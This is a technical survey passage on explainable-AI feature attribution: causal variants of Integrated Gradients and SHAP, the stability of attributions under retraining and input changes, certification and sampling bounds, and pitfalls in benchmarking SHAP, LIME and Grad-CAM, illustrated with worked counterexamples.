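Shapley-based causal scores take a lot of computation with thousands of features. Causal Integrated Gradients (CIG), from Michiels and colleagues, needs one pass along a path. It evaluates the model at the same points as ordinary IG but divides the credit differently. At each point, it splits a feature's movement into a part that the feature's causal parents explain and a residual. It credits the residual to the feature and the rest to the parents.

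The earlier model f = x₁ uses only income. If both features move from 0 to 1 and job tenure raises expected income by 0.8 per unit, 0.8 of income's movement comes from tenure. CIG gives 0.8 to tenure and 0.2 to income, while ordinary IG gives 0 to tenure and 1 to income. The causal Shapley values were 0.4 for tenure and 0.6 for income. CIG matches the variant of these values that considers only feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

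The basic version passes credit back one step in the graph. If x₁ determines x₂, x₂ determines x₃, and the model uses only x₃, the basic version gives all the credit to x₂, while a two-step version gives it to x₁. The implementation goes back at most two steps.

To find the part of each feature that its parents explain, CIG trains surrogate models that predict the feature from its parents. Each surrogate is a sum of flexible curves, one per parent, so it cannot represent interactions between parents. CIG estimates the residual's rate of change from the difference between neighbouring points on the path. This estimate and the usual endpoint sum both have errors of order 1/K for K steps, and in the team's tests the completeness gap roughly halved with each doubling of K. With 100 steps, the gap was 0.14% to 0.20% of the output difference. Ordinary IG's gap was below 0.00001%, but that test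 used a linear model, for which IG is exact.

The 1/K rate describes convergence to the score implied by a given graph and surrogates. No theorem bounds the further error from the surrogates or shows that the limit is a causal effect. The completeness check cannot detect a wrong graph or an inaccurate surrogate, because Michiels and colleagues prove that completeness holds for any graph and any differentiable surrogate. If the arrow in the income example is reversed, CIG returns 1 for income and 0 for tenure, and the total is still 1.

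### How CIG performed

The first test compared scores with effects from Pearl's do-calculus in simulated systems of 100 to 1,000 features. For features without parents, CIG's ranking agreed almost perfectly with the ranking by true effect. Causal Shapley values agreed slightly less well, and ordinary IG much less well. Both causal methods used the true mechanisms, though CIG did nearly as well with learned surrogates. The causal Shapley values came from only ten permutations, or four in systems of 464 or more features, so sampling error may explain part of their lower agreement.

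The second test used Dyngen, a simulator of gene activity, with about 2,400 genes and a known regulatory network. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the question was whether the scores would pick out the transcription factors (genes that control other genes) driving the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one 100, CIG scored 97.8. The team then damaged the part of the graph that links these driving genes:

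| Change to the graph | 25% of edges | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Edges reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False edges added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Added edges do little harm, probably because there is no relationship for the surrogate to learn, so it gives them almost no weight. That reasoning does not apply to a false edge between two genes with a hidden common cause, because the surrogate would learn a real correlation, like the slope of 0.5 in the first example, and pass credit along the edge.

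The third test used real blood cells, some exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. A network learned to tell exposed cells from the rest using 6,941 genes. The graph came from OmniPath, a database of known interactions, with 399 of 12,136 edges removed to eliminate cycles. CIG ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon well above other genes, with an enrichment score two to three times those of IG and DeepSHAP, a fast SHAP approximation for neural networks. The list of responsive factors came from SCENIC, a tool that also relies on curated knowledge of transcription factors, so the check is not fully independent.

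IG and DeepSHAP were much better than CIG at finding the genes whose activity changed most. Of their top ten genes in each cell type, 94% to 100% had changed significantly, compared with 34% to 52% for CIG. Michiels and colleagues attribute this to CIG's higher ranking of upstream regulators, whose own activity often changes little.

Missing variables are a more serious problem. In simulated systems like those of the first test, leaving one of a feature's two parents out of the graph raised the median error in the indirect effects from 29% to between 74% and 79%.

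### Learning the graph from the same data

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without a known causal graph. It learns one with the PC algorithm, which starts with every pair of variables connected and removes an edge when the two are independent given some of the others. IDA then estimates the strength of each remaining edge. Causal SHAP computes Shapley values with a causal value function and multiplies each by a weight γᵢ, which is the feature's share of the total estimated effect on the real outcome, ignoring signs. Finally, it rescales the weighted values to sum to f(x) − E[f(X)].

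The paper proves that the final scores have the right total, which rescaling guarantees whenever the unscaled scores don't sum to zero. Rescaling can violate the SHAP consistency axiom, however, and the paper proves the axiom only for the unscaled scores, though it states that the result carries over. Suppose two independent features are each one unit above their means and have weights 0.9 and 0.1. For f = x₁ + x₂, the weighted scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and rescaling to a total of 2 gives 1.8 and 0.2. For f = x₁, the only nonzero score is 0.9, which rescaling turns into 1. The first feature contributes the same amount to every coalition in both models, so the axiom requires equal scores, but its final scores are 1.8 and 1.

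Rescaling can also reverse signs. If f = x₁ − 1.4x₂ and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the weighted scores are 0.6 and −0.56. They sum to 0.04, but the required total is −0.4, so rescaling multiplies both by −10. The first feature then gets a score of −6, even though it raises the output by 1.

The paper does not prove that the learned graph is correct or that the scores converge to a causal quantity. Ng and colleagues assume that no hidden variables exist, but even then the PC algorithm often cannot tell which way an edge points, because different graphs can imply the same independences. Given only X and Y from the first example, it would leave the edge undirected. The estimated effect is 0.5 if X affects Y and 0 if Y affects X. Causal SHAP averages such estimates, which would give 0.25. This is wrong under both of these graphs and under the true one.

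In a simulated lung-cancer dataset, the PC algorithm recovered the right graph. Coffee drinking was correlated with cancer risk but did not cause cancer. Causal SHAP gave it a score of 0, while KernelSHAP gave it 1.95. Marginal SHAP gave it 1.82, which indicates that the model used coffee drinking as an input. The score of 0 therefore correctly reflects that coffee drinking does not cause the disease, but it would mislead someone auditing the model.

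Causal SHAP also came closest to the reference scores for smoking and stress, which were computed by running SHAP without the coffee feature. The paper labels the errors as root mean squared when they are sums of squared errors, but this doesn't change the ranking. On two medical datasets with no known graph, the team added features in order of importance and measured how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP had the highest area under the ROC curve on both, but it led the next best method by less than 0.001, and the standard deviation across runs was about 0.02.

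## Checking that attributions survive retraining and small input changes

A bank may retrain its credit model every quarter, and an applicant may correct a small mistake on her form. If either change reverses the explanation she was given, a precise estimate of the old attribution scores is of little use to her.

Whether attributions survive retraining is a question of statistical consistency. Let f be the model that unlimited training data would produce, and fₙ the model trained on n examples. We want the attribution for f but can only compute the one for fₙ. For Shapley values, the two attributions are close if f and fₙ have similar outputs at the inputs that the value function uses.

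### Close models have close Shapley values

Suppose the outputs of two models, f and g, differ by at most ε at every input evaluated, including those that mix the applicant's values with a baseline's.

1. Each v(S) is an output or an average of outputs, so the models' values of v(S) differ by at most ε.
2. The change when feature i joins S is the difference between two such values, so it differs by at most 2ε.
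3. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, with weights that sum to 1, so it also differs by at most 2ε.

The loan model f = x₁x₂ shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. If retraining raises the output by 0.01 whenever income is present and lowers it by 0.01 otherwise, the scores move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.52, 0.50). Income's score changes by 0.02, twice the change in output.

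With a single baseline input, Shapley values depend on the model's output at only 2ᵈ points. If fₙ converges to f at each of them, the Shapley values converge at the same rate. LIME's default limit for tabular data is the difference between two weighted averages of the output, so it also converges when the outputs do.

### Gradients can change while outputs barely move

The function sin(n²x)/n stays within 1/n of zero, but its slope at x = 0 is n. With n = 100, adding it to a model changes every output by at most 0.01 and changes the gradient at 0 by 100. As n grows, the outputs approach those of the original model while the change in the gradient at 0 keeps growing.

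Integrated Gradients (IG) can fail in the same way. If we add sin(n²(x₁ − x₂))/n to the loan model and use (0, 0) as the baseline input, the added function is always 0 along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1). But its slope on that line is n in the direction of income and −n in the direction of tenure. With n = 100, IG therefore adds 100 to income's score and subtracts 100 from tenure's. The total is unchanged, so the scores still pass a completeness check. The Baseline Shapley scores change by only 0.003.

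A proof for gradients also needs a bound on curvature. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε, and the second derivative of that difference never exceeds M in magnitude, their slopes differ by at most √(2εM), which is 0.14 for ε = 0.01 and M = 1. SmoothGrad doesn't need the curvature bound. If the models' outputs are within ε of each other at all the noisy inputs, Stein's lemma shows that each SmoothGrad score, averaged over infinitely many samples, differs by at most 0.80ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

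Grad-CAM can highlight different regions even when the outputs are identical. In a network that ends in average pooling, for example, rearranging the positions within the last feature maps moves the highlighted region without changing the class score.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (March 2026), Thackshanaramana claimed that SHAP values converge within a model class, such as tree ensembles, but stay different between classes. For the main experiment, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds each. Thackshanaramana kept the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class (about 68%) and computed Spearman's rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models, where 1 means that the two models rank the features identically.

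In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. The average was 0.676 for pairs of tree models and 0.415 for a tree model paired with the logistic regression. The top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of pairs. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, XGBoost (a boosted-tree method) and the logistic regression classified some of the same defendants as high-risk, but for those defendants XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions and the logistic regression gave the most to age.

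A smaller experiment compared three classes:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed with each other barely more than models from different classes did, a limitation Thackshanaramana acknowledges. Model class therefore explains only part of the disagreement.

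Some of the gap between trees and linear models may also come from the experimental set-up. Two models can predict the same class with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, in which case ε is at least 0.4 and the 2ε bound allows large differences in attributions. The experiment also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these may use different value functions. With LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078.

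The paper's strongest evidence for agreement within a model class is a correlation of exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models trained on the same data with different seeds. But XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree, so a new seed probably reproduced the same model. The experiments varied the seed, the split and the model class, but not the amount of training data, so they do not test whether scores converge with more data.

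### The convergence lemma

The claim about growing data rests on a lemma that if two tree models make the same predictions on the data, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores approaches 1 as the dataset grows. According to the proof, both models approach the same best prediction function on average over the data, and SHAP scores depend only on the function, so the scores and their ranks must agree.

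Average accuracy on the data does not constrain a model's output at unnatural inputs, which leaves a gap in this argument. Suppose half of all applicants have both a high income and a long tenure, and the other half have neither. One tree outputs 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and another outputs 1 for a long tenure and 0 otherwise. They agree on every applicant, however many there are. But marginal SHAP also evaluates a high income with a short tenure, where the first tree outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. For an applicant with both advantages, the first tree's scores are (0.5, 0) and the second's are (0, 0.5), a rank correlation of −1. The version of TreeSHAP that uses training counts gives the same scores.

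The features don't have to be perfectly correlated. If 1% of applicants have one advantage without the other, the trees disagree on only those applicants, and their attribution scores for someone with both advantages are still (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The argument works for marginal SHAP if the mixed inputs are not too rare in the data. If no combination of values is more than C times as common among the mixed inputs as among real people, the mean squared difference between two models on the mixed inputs is at most C times their mean squared difference on the data. If the features are independent, C is 1. In the example with 1% of exceptions, C is 50, so the models have to be much more accurate before their scores agree. For correlated normal features, no finite C exists.

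The exact conditional value function avoids the problem because it averages only over combinations that occur. In the example with no exceptions, it gives both trees the scores (0.25, 0.25). These scores are tied, and the proof's last step fails at ties because it treats rank correlation as continuous. Scores of (0.100, 0.101) and (0.101, 0.100) differ by only 0.001 per feature but have a rank correlation of −1. The scores of ten irrelevant features can all converge to 0 while their order keeps changing. A proof should therefore bound the scores, and cover ranks only where the target scores are clearly separated.

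The claim of a lasting gap between model classes is more plausible, because a linear model cannot represent an interaction however much data it is trained on. But the paper's claim that the gap disappears when the true function has no interactions is wrong. If the outcome is x₁² + 0.1x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best linear fit has a coefficient of zero for x₁, while x₁ receives most of the attribution in a good tree ensemble.

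Users can test for convergence by training on, for example, a quarter, a half and all of the data, and explaining the same applicants each time. Keeping the baseline inputs and the random feature orders fixed makes the comparison more precise. With permutation sampling, two models' estimated scores for a feature then differ by at most twice the largest difference between their outputs at the points evaluated. If accuracy has levelled off but the scores still change, the models' outputs probably differ on inputs that combine an applicant's features with baseline values.

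When several trained models are available, Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of models for each prediction. Where this average exceeded 0.7 among four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% where it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets, so they may not apply to others.

### Bounds for removal-based methods

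Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove more general bounds for methods that score features by removing them, such as SHAP and leave-one-out. For Shapley values with a baseline input or the marginal value function, their bound for two models f and g is

‖φ(f, x) − φ(g, x)‖ ≤ 2√d × max |f − g|.

This is the 2ε bound applied to all d features at once. It is loose for Shapley values, because at most one feature can reach a difference of 2ε. The maximum is over all possible inputs, except with the conditional value function, where it is only over inputs that can occur in the data.

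They also cover the case where only some of the mixed inputs are realistic. Suppose two classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1 differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, and 90% of the mixed inputs for a coalition are realistic. The coalition's value v(S) can then differ between the classifiers by 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109. If this holds for every coalition, a Shapley value can differ by nearly 0.22. An adversary can exploit this by building a model that discriminates when given real applicants' data but not when given the inputs that SHAP or LIME generates. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that hid a model's use of sensitive features this way, and a later finding that conditional removal can expose it.

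For a change of input from x to y, the bound is

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, y)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − y‖,

where L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. For a linear model, the marginal scores move by at most L × ‖x − y‖, so with 20 features the bound is about nine times too large.

The conditional version replaces L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest absolute output and M limits how fast the distribution of the absent features changes when the present ones do. For two standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.8, M can be set to 1.05. If L = B = 1, the constant rises from 1 to 3.1, and with a correlation of 0.99 it rises to about 11. Conditional scores are better protected against changes to the model away from the data, but have weaker guarantees against changes to the input.

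The input bound covers ReLU networks but not tree models, whose outputs jump at each split. Plain gradients have no such guarantee for ReLU networks. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with a baseline input of 0, moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the Shapley value from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0.

L is hard to compute for a large network, but training can reduce it. In experiments on wine quality and handwritten digits, Lin and colleagues found that Shapley values changed less when the input changed if the network was trained with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

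### Certifying that a prediction holds

Stability certificates apply to an input that keeps only the top-scoring features and sets the rest to zero. They guarantee that the predicted class stays the same if some of the missing features are restored, but they do not limit how much the attribution scores change.

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) obtains a stability guarantee by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's class probabilities over many randomly masked copies of the input. Each copy keeps any given feature with probability λ.

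1. Adding r features to the explanation affects a masked copy only if the copy keeps at least one of them, which has a probability of at most rλ.
2. Each class probability therefore changes by at most rλ.
3. The gap between the two most likely classes shrinks by at most 2rλ, so the predicted class cannot change while r is below gap/(2λ).

With λ = 1/8 and a gap of 0.6, this formula certifies any addition of up to two features. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, certifying even one added feature requires λ to be at most 1/2. The same formula certifies the removal of features outside the explanation when the gap is measured on the full input.

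The proof does not require the features' masks to be independent, so the team could compute the smoothed output exactly using a structured set of 64 masks, without averaging over all 2ᵈ masks.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which loses accuracy as λ falls. The loss was larger for ResNet50 than for the transformers tested. The certified numbers were also conservative. When the team attacked the explanations of 250 images, the predictions often stayed the same after changes to as much as half the input.

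Xue and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, IG and the plain gradient by what share of the features each needed to produce an explanation that kept the original class and stayed stable when one feature was added or removed. SHAP tended to need the fewest and the plain gradient the most, but many of the curves were close, and they do not consider the result decisive.

### Estimating stability by sampling

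*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents soft stability, which works with the original classifier. The stability rate τ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random set of up to r features is added to the explanation. To estimate τ, one draws N such sets and calculates the fraction that leave the prediction unchanged.

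Each draw gives 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more by 2 exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. The number of features does not matter, because τ is a single probability. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes about 15,000 samples.

The paper also gives a sampling certificate for "hard" stability, meaning that no addition of up to r features changes the prediction. If the prediction stays the same for all 22 sampled additions, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of additions change it. That is weaker than hard stability. With 147 patches left to add and r = 2, there are 10,879 possible additions. If only one of them changes the prediction, a test of 150 samples will miss it nearly 99% of the time.

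The radius r also needs careful interpretation because it is the maximum number of patches added, and the typical number can be much smaller. Most sets of up to two patches contain exactly two, so τ at r = 2 mainly describes adding two. But at r = 100, a random set contains about 74 of the 147 patches, because sets of around half the patches are by far the most numerous.

Jin and colleagues tested three image networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets. Each explanation consisted of the top 25% of features. On images, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than IG and MFABA, another gradient-based method, and all four beat a random choice of features. The methods differed little on RoBERTa.

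The team shows these rates as curves, but its blog, DebugML, gives figures for one photograph at r = 2. The rate was 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP, although the two explanations looked similar. The difference is well beyond the sampling error at 150 samples, but one image is little evidence of which method is generally more stable.

A high rate can also be misleading, because the definition compares each prediction with the model's prediction for the explanation alone. If the model calls every mostly black image an axolotl, an explanation of a sea turtle will look stable as long as the image stays mostly black. Users should therefore also report whether the model predicts the same class for the explanation alone as for the full image.

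Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. In their theorem, smoothing multiplies the gap between 1 and a lower bound on τ by λ, so a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8 with λ = 0.5. However, the theorem assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, and smoothing can shrink that distance too. For example, if a model predicts from the sign of a weighted sum of the features present, smoothing multiplies the sum by λ, so the predictions and τ stay the same.

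### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, measure how much the attribution map itself changes when the image does. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, covers four networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. It makes five changes to each image:

- a rotation of 15 degrees,
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels,
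- a 50% increase in brightness,
- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15,
- JPEG compression at quality 40.

The benchmark keeps a pair of images only if the predicted class stays the same. Without this rule, the benchmark would penalise a method for correctly giving a new explanation for a new prediction. The rule does not require the same confidence, so the model's output may still differ considerably between the two images.

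Three measures compare the two maps: structural similarity (how well local patterns match), rank correlation, and the Jaccard index of the 100 highest values. The benchmark rescales rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, then averages the three measures to get the composite score. The published rank correlations use this rescaled range, where 0.5 means no correlation, so the table converts them back to the usual scale of −1 to 1.

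| Method | Structural similarity, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| IG | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

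Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of features comparatively well, based on a figure of 0.58, but this is only 0.16 on the usual scale. GradientSHAP is a form of expected gradients. The benchmark uses an all-zero baseline for both GradientSHAP and IG, so the two methods estimate the same quantity unless GradientSHAP adds noise to the input. Its slightly lower scores may therefore reflect only sampling error.

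Grad-CAM ranked first for every combination of network and dataset, but much of its advantage probably comes from its low resolution. On a typical network here, each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the center by about 21 pixels, which is less than one cell but enough to misalign a detailed IG map completely. The paper doesn't describe rotating the second map back before the comparison, so a detailed map that followed the object perfectly would still score badly.

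LIME divides the original and the changed image into superpixels separately, so its regions can move even if the model treats both images alike. Some of the instability may also come from the random seed, since LIME's attributions vary between seeds even on an unchanged image.

The published figures on discarded images are inconsistent. On average, 0.1% of pairs survived the shift, 0.8% the brightening and 1.0% the compression, compared with about a third for rotation and noise. The highest survival rates for the five changes average 41%, but the paper reports an average of 63% for ImageNet. It also reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but the highest rate for the shift was 0.6%, which is at most 240 of ImageNet's 40,000 images. Grad-CAM's reported average on ImageNet is 0.722, which is below its reported range of 0.790 to 0.829 across the four networks. The order of the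 methods is consistent throughout, but the exact scores need confirmation.

The CIFAR-10 and COCO results add little support because the networks kept their ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 and were given a new output layer for COCO without any training on that dataset.

LIME comes last here but near the top in Jin and colleagues' image tests. Both results can be right because LIME may pick patches that keep the prediction steady when other patches are restored, yet produce a different map after the image is rotated. The stability rate is the better measure of whether the chosen features are enough for the prediction. The change in the map matters more when people will compare explanations across similar images, but low change alone is not evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score on this benchmark.

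## Setting up a fair comparison with SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM

Which method looks best depends on the test, as LIME's opposite results in the two stability studies show. A claim that a new method beats SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM is therefore only as good as the set-up behind it. A fair comparison takes these steps in order:

1. Decide what question the scores should answer, and choose measures that test it.
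2. Give every method the same model output, features and baseline input.
3. Name the exact variant and settings of each comparison method.
4. Allow each method the same number of model calls and the same amount of tuning.
5. Show that each method's scores have converged.
6. Score all the methods on the same examples, keeping these separate from the ones used for tuning, and test the differences.

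### The same output, features and baseline input

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) used SHAP to explain a model's score before it was converted to a probability, and LIME to explain the probability itself. For the neural network in that study, the two explanations can give a feature opposite signs, so the study never compares SHAP values with LIME values. For example, with three or more classes, a feature can raise a class's raw score but lower its probability if it raises another class's score more. Both methods accept any output, so using the same output for both avoids this problem.

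A region's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. If a model multiplies three pixels, all on, each pixel has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the first two sum to 2/3. If those two are merged into one superpixel, the model multiplies two features, and the superpixel gets 1/2. KernelSHAP and LIME should therefore run on the same regions that the comparison will score. For Grad-CAM, the natural regions are the cells of its feature map. On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a 7 by 7 map, these are 49 squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

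Categorical features cause a similar problem in tables. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) explained a random forest that predicts income from census data. The forest takes 106 columns as input because each category, such as an occupation, has its own yes/no column, but Patel applied SHAP and LIME to the 12 original features. Otherwise occupation would have had 15 separate scores, and LIME would have generated samples of people with two occupations or none.

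Attribution methods can use different baseline inputs without anyone noticing. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes an attribution method called the Routing Game and tests it on photographs. In these tests, LIME replaces a missing superpixel with its own average color, KernelSHAP uses the average color of the whole image, and IG starts from black. The deletion test also uses the image average, so it matches KernelSHAP's baseline but not LIME's. Filling a patch of plain blue sky with its own average color changes nothing, so LIME gives the patch a score near zero, but the deletion test fills it with a different color and may well change the output.

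### Settings that handicap the comparison methods

A comparison should state LIME's distance, kernel width and number of samples together, because a width of 0.25 that works with cosine distance leaves almost no useful samples with Euclidean distance. Patel turned off tabular LIME's default binning, after which each LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature. In a linear model this slope is βᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the standard deviation, while the marginal SHAP value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the mean. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a SHAP score of 0 for income, however steep the slope. Multiplying the LIME coefficient by (xᵢ − μᵢ)/sᵢ puts the two on the same scale.

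The library version of KernelSHAP selects features by default and can set small scores to exactly zero, which creates ties in rankings and breaks completeness. Patel also switched this off. Chen and colleagues note that the library uses paired sampling and sampling without replacement, and a custom implementation that lacks them can be a weak baseline. The number of samples matters too. *Playing the Network Backward* uses 2M + 2,048 samples for M features, or 2,208 for 80 superpixels. The same rule would give 8,192 samples for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, where KernelSHAP did worse than a vector of zeros even with 100,000.

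For Grad-CAM, the main choices are which layer to use and how to enlarge the map. The last feature maps are the fair default because the method's only exactness result applies there. Smooth enlargement interpolates between cells, which adds detail the network never computed. A pixel-by-pixel test scores that added detail along with the map, so it is better to score whole cells.

### Model calls, tuning and convergence

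Patel gave KernelSHAP 1,500 coalitions with 40 background rows each, or 60,000 model evaluations per explanation, and gave LIME 5,000 evaluations. Patel acknowledges that the budgets are unequal and reports that LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between repeats. Twelve times as many samples would reduce LIME's random variation by a factor of about √12, or 3.5, so the unequal budgets could explain most of that gap.

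Extra model calls do not change Grad-CAM's result, so the clearest plot shows each sampling method's score against the number of calls, with Grad-CAM as a single point. Forward and backward passes need to be counted separately because they take different amounts of compute.

Unequal tuning is harder to spot. *Playing the Network Backward* tried up to 672 configurations of the Routing Game, but only one each of LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM. It chose the settings on 50 images and tested them on 565 others. This removes the advantage of settings that happened to suit the first 50 images, but not the advantage of tuning the Routing Game to the measure used in the comparison. On a vision transformer, tuning raised the share of the Routing Game's scores that fell on the object from 0.51 to 0.71. KernelSHAP beat the untuned Routing Game with 0.57 on its one setting, and its score after tuning is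 unknown. The paper does publish every grid of settings it used.

Each method needs a convergence check before scoring. Patel explained the same inputs with different seeds and used the differences as a noise floor. Patel then grouped people's ages into bins before passing them to the forest. LIME's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in only two of six versions of this change. The other four may still have had an effect, because Patel used the same random draws before and after binning but different draws for the floor. Reusing the draws cancels some of the noise, so real changes can fall below the floor. Sarpong and Commey advise checking each method against a run with a larger budget before treating any disagreement between methods as real.

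### Measures that favor their own target

The natural measure for a new Shapley estimator is its relative squared error against exact values, ‖φ̂ − φ‖² / ‖φ‖², on a model for which TreeSHAP can compute them. This error doesn't show whether Shapley values were the right quantity to estimate.

Scoring every method against exact Shapley values is unfair to methods with other targets. For the loan applicant with f = x₁x₂, the exact Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), and LIME with a very narrow kernel converges to (1, 1). LIME's error against the Shapley values is 1, the same as for reporting zeros, even though LIME has computed its own target perfectly.

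Signed errors make even less sense for Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU turns negative contributions into 0. An otherwise perfect map then has an error of 2 wherever a position contributes −2. Software usually rescales the map as well, so its values are no longer in the units of the output. One can compare the map before the ReLU and the rescaling, or set every method's negative scores to zero and compare only the rankings.

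Infidelity looks more neutral. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change:

E[ (Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ],

where I is a random change to the input. The formula multiplies φᵢ by the size of the change, so φᵢ has to be a slope. Methods that return contributions, such as IG, must first divide each score by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. Sarpong and Commey give the scores that minimise infidelity:

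φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[ I × (f(x) − f(x − I)) ].

Minimizing infidelity is another regression, and the choice of the perturbation I determines which method scores best. If I is Gaussian noise, then by Stein's lemma φ* is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. If I removes coalitions with the KernelSHAP weights, the best scores that satisfy completeness are the Shapley values. Infidelity is still a fair test of how well scores predict the effect of one kind of change, provided the user cares about that kind of change and it was not chosen to suit the method being proposed.

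### Removing features, with and without retraining

*RISE* (2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves. Deletion replaces features with their baseline values, highest attribution score first, and records the class probability after each step, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from the baseline input and adds features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both metrics use only the ranking of the features and can give the model images unlike any it was trained on.

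*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion curves and spread-out maps score better on insertion curves. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, but the paper's own method also does best on deletion. Reporting both curves avoids the suspicion that the metric was chosen to suit the method.

Ranking features by absolute score can also make a comparison unfair, and *Playing the Network Backward* does this for all its methods. Suppose f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃, with every feature on and a baseline input of zeros. Deleting features in order of signed score takes the output from 2 to −1, −2 and 0, and the curve's average height is −0.67. Deleting them in order of absolute score takes it from 2 to −1, 1 and 0, with an average height of 0.33. The scores are exact and identical in both cases, but they look much worse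 in the second because the test removes evidence against the class too early. Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so both orders are the same for it.

ROAR (remove and retrain) deals with the unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) removes the highest-scoring share of pixels from every image, retrains on the altered images and measures the new network's accuracy. An attribution method does well if accuracy drops more than it does when randomly chosen pixels are removed. The paper runs each training five times, so comparing five methods at five levels of removal would take 125 trainings. A method can score well by finding information that a network could use to predict the class, which may differ from what the original network used.

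*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR and a related measure, ROAD, are persistently biased toward blurry maps. This is probably because a newly trained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbors, but not a solid missing patch. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, InputIBA, until InputIBA's maps were smoothed. Anyone using ROAR to compare a method with Grad-CAM should therefore also score a blurred copy of each map.

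### An OR of two features

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and the baseline input has neither feature. Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing either one alone leaves the output at 1.

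In a test that deletes one feature at a time, the Shapley values would count as wrong and scores of zero would do better. The table gives the mean squared difference between the drop in output predicted from the scores and the actual drop.

| Features deleted | Scores (0, 0) | Scores (1/3, 1/3) | Scores (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Either one or both, all three equally often | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
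| Both together | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |

Each column has the better result in one row. LIME's result can be close to either column's, depending on the kernel width. Its score for each feature is a/(1 + a), where a is the weight of a sample with one feature off. A wide kernel gives 1/2 and a very narrow one gives nearly 0.

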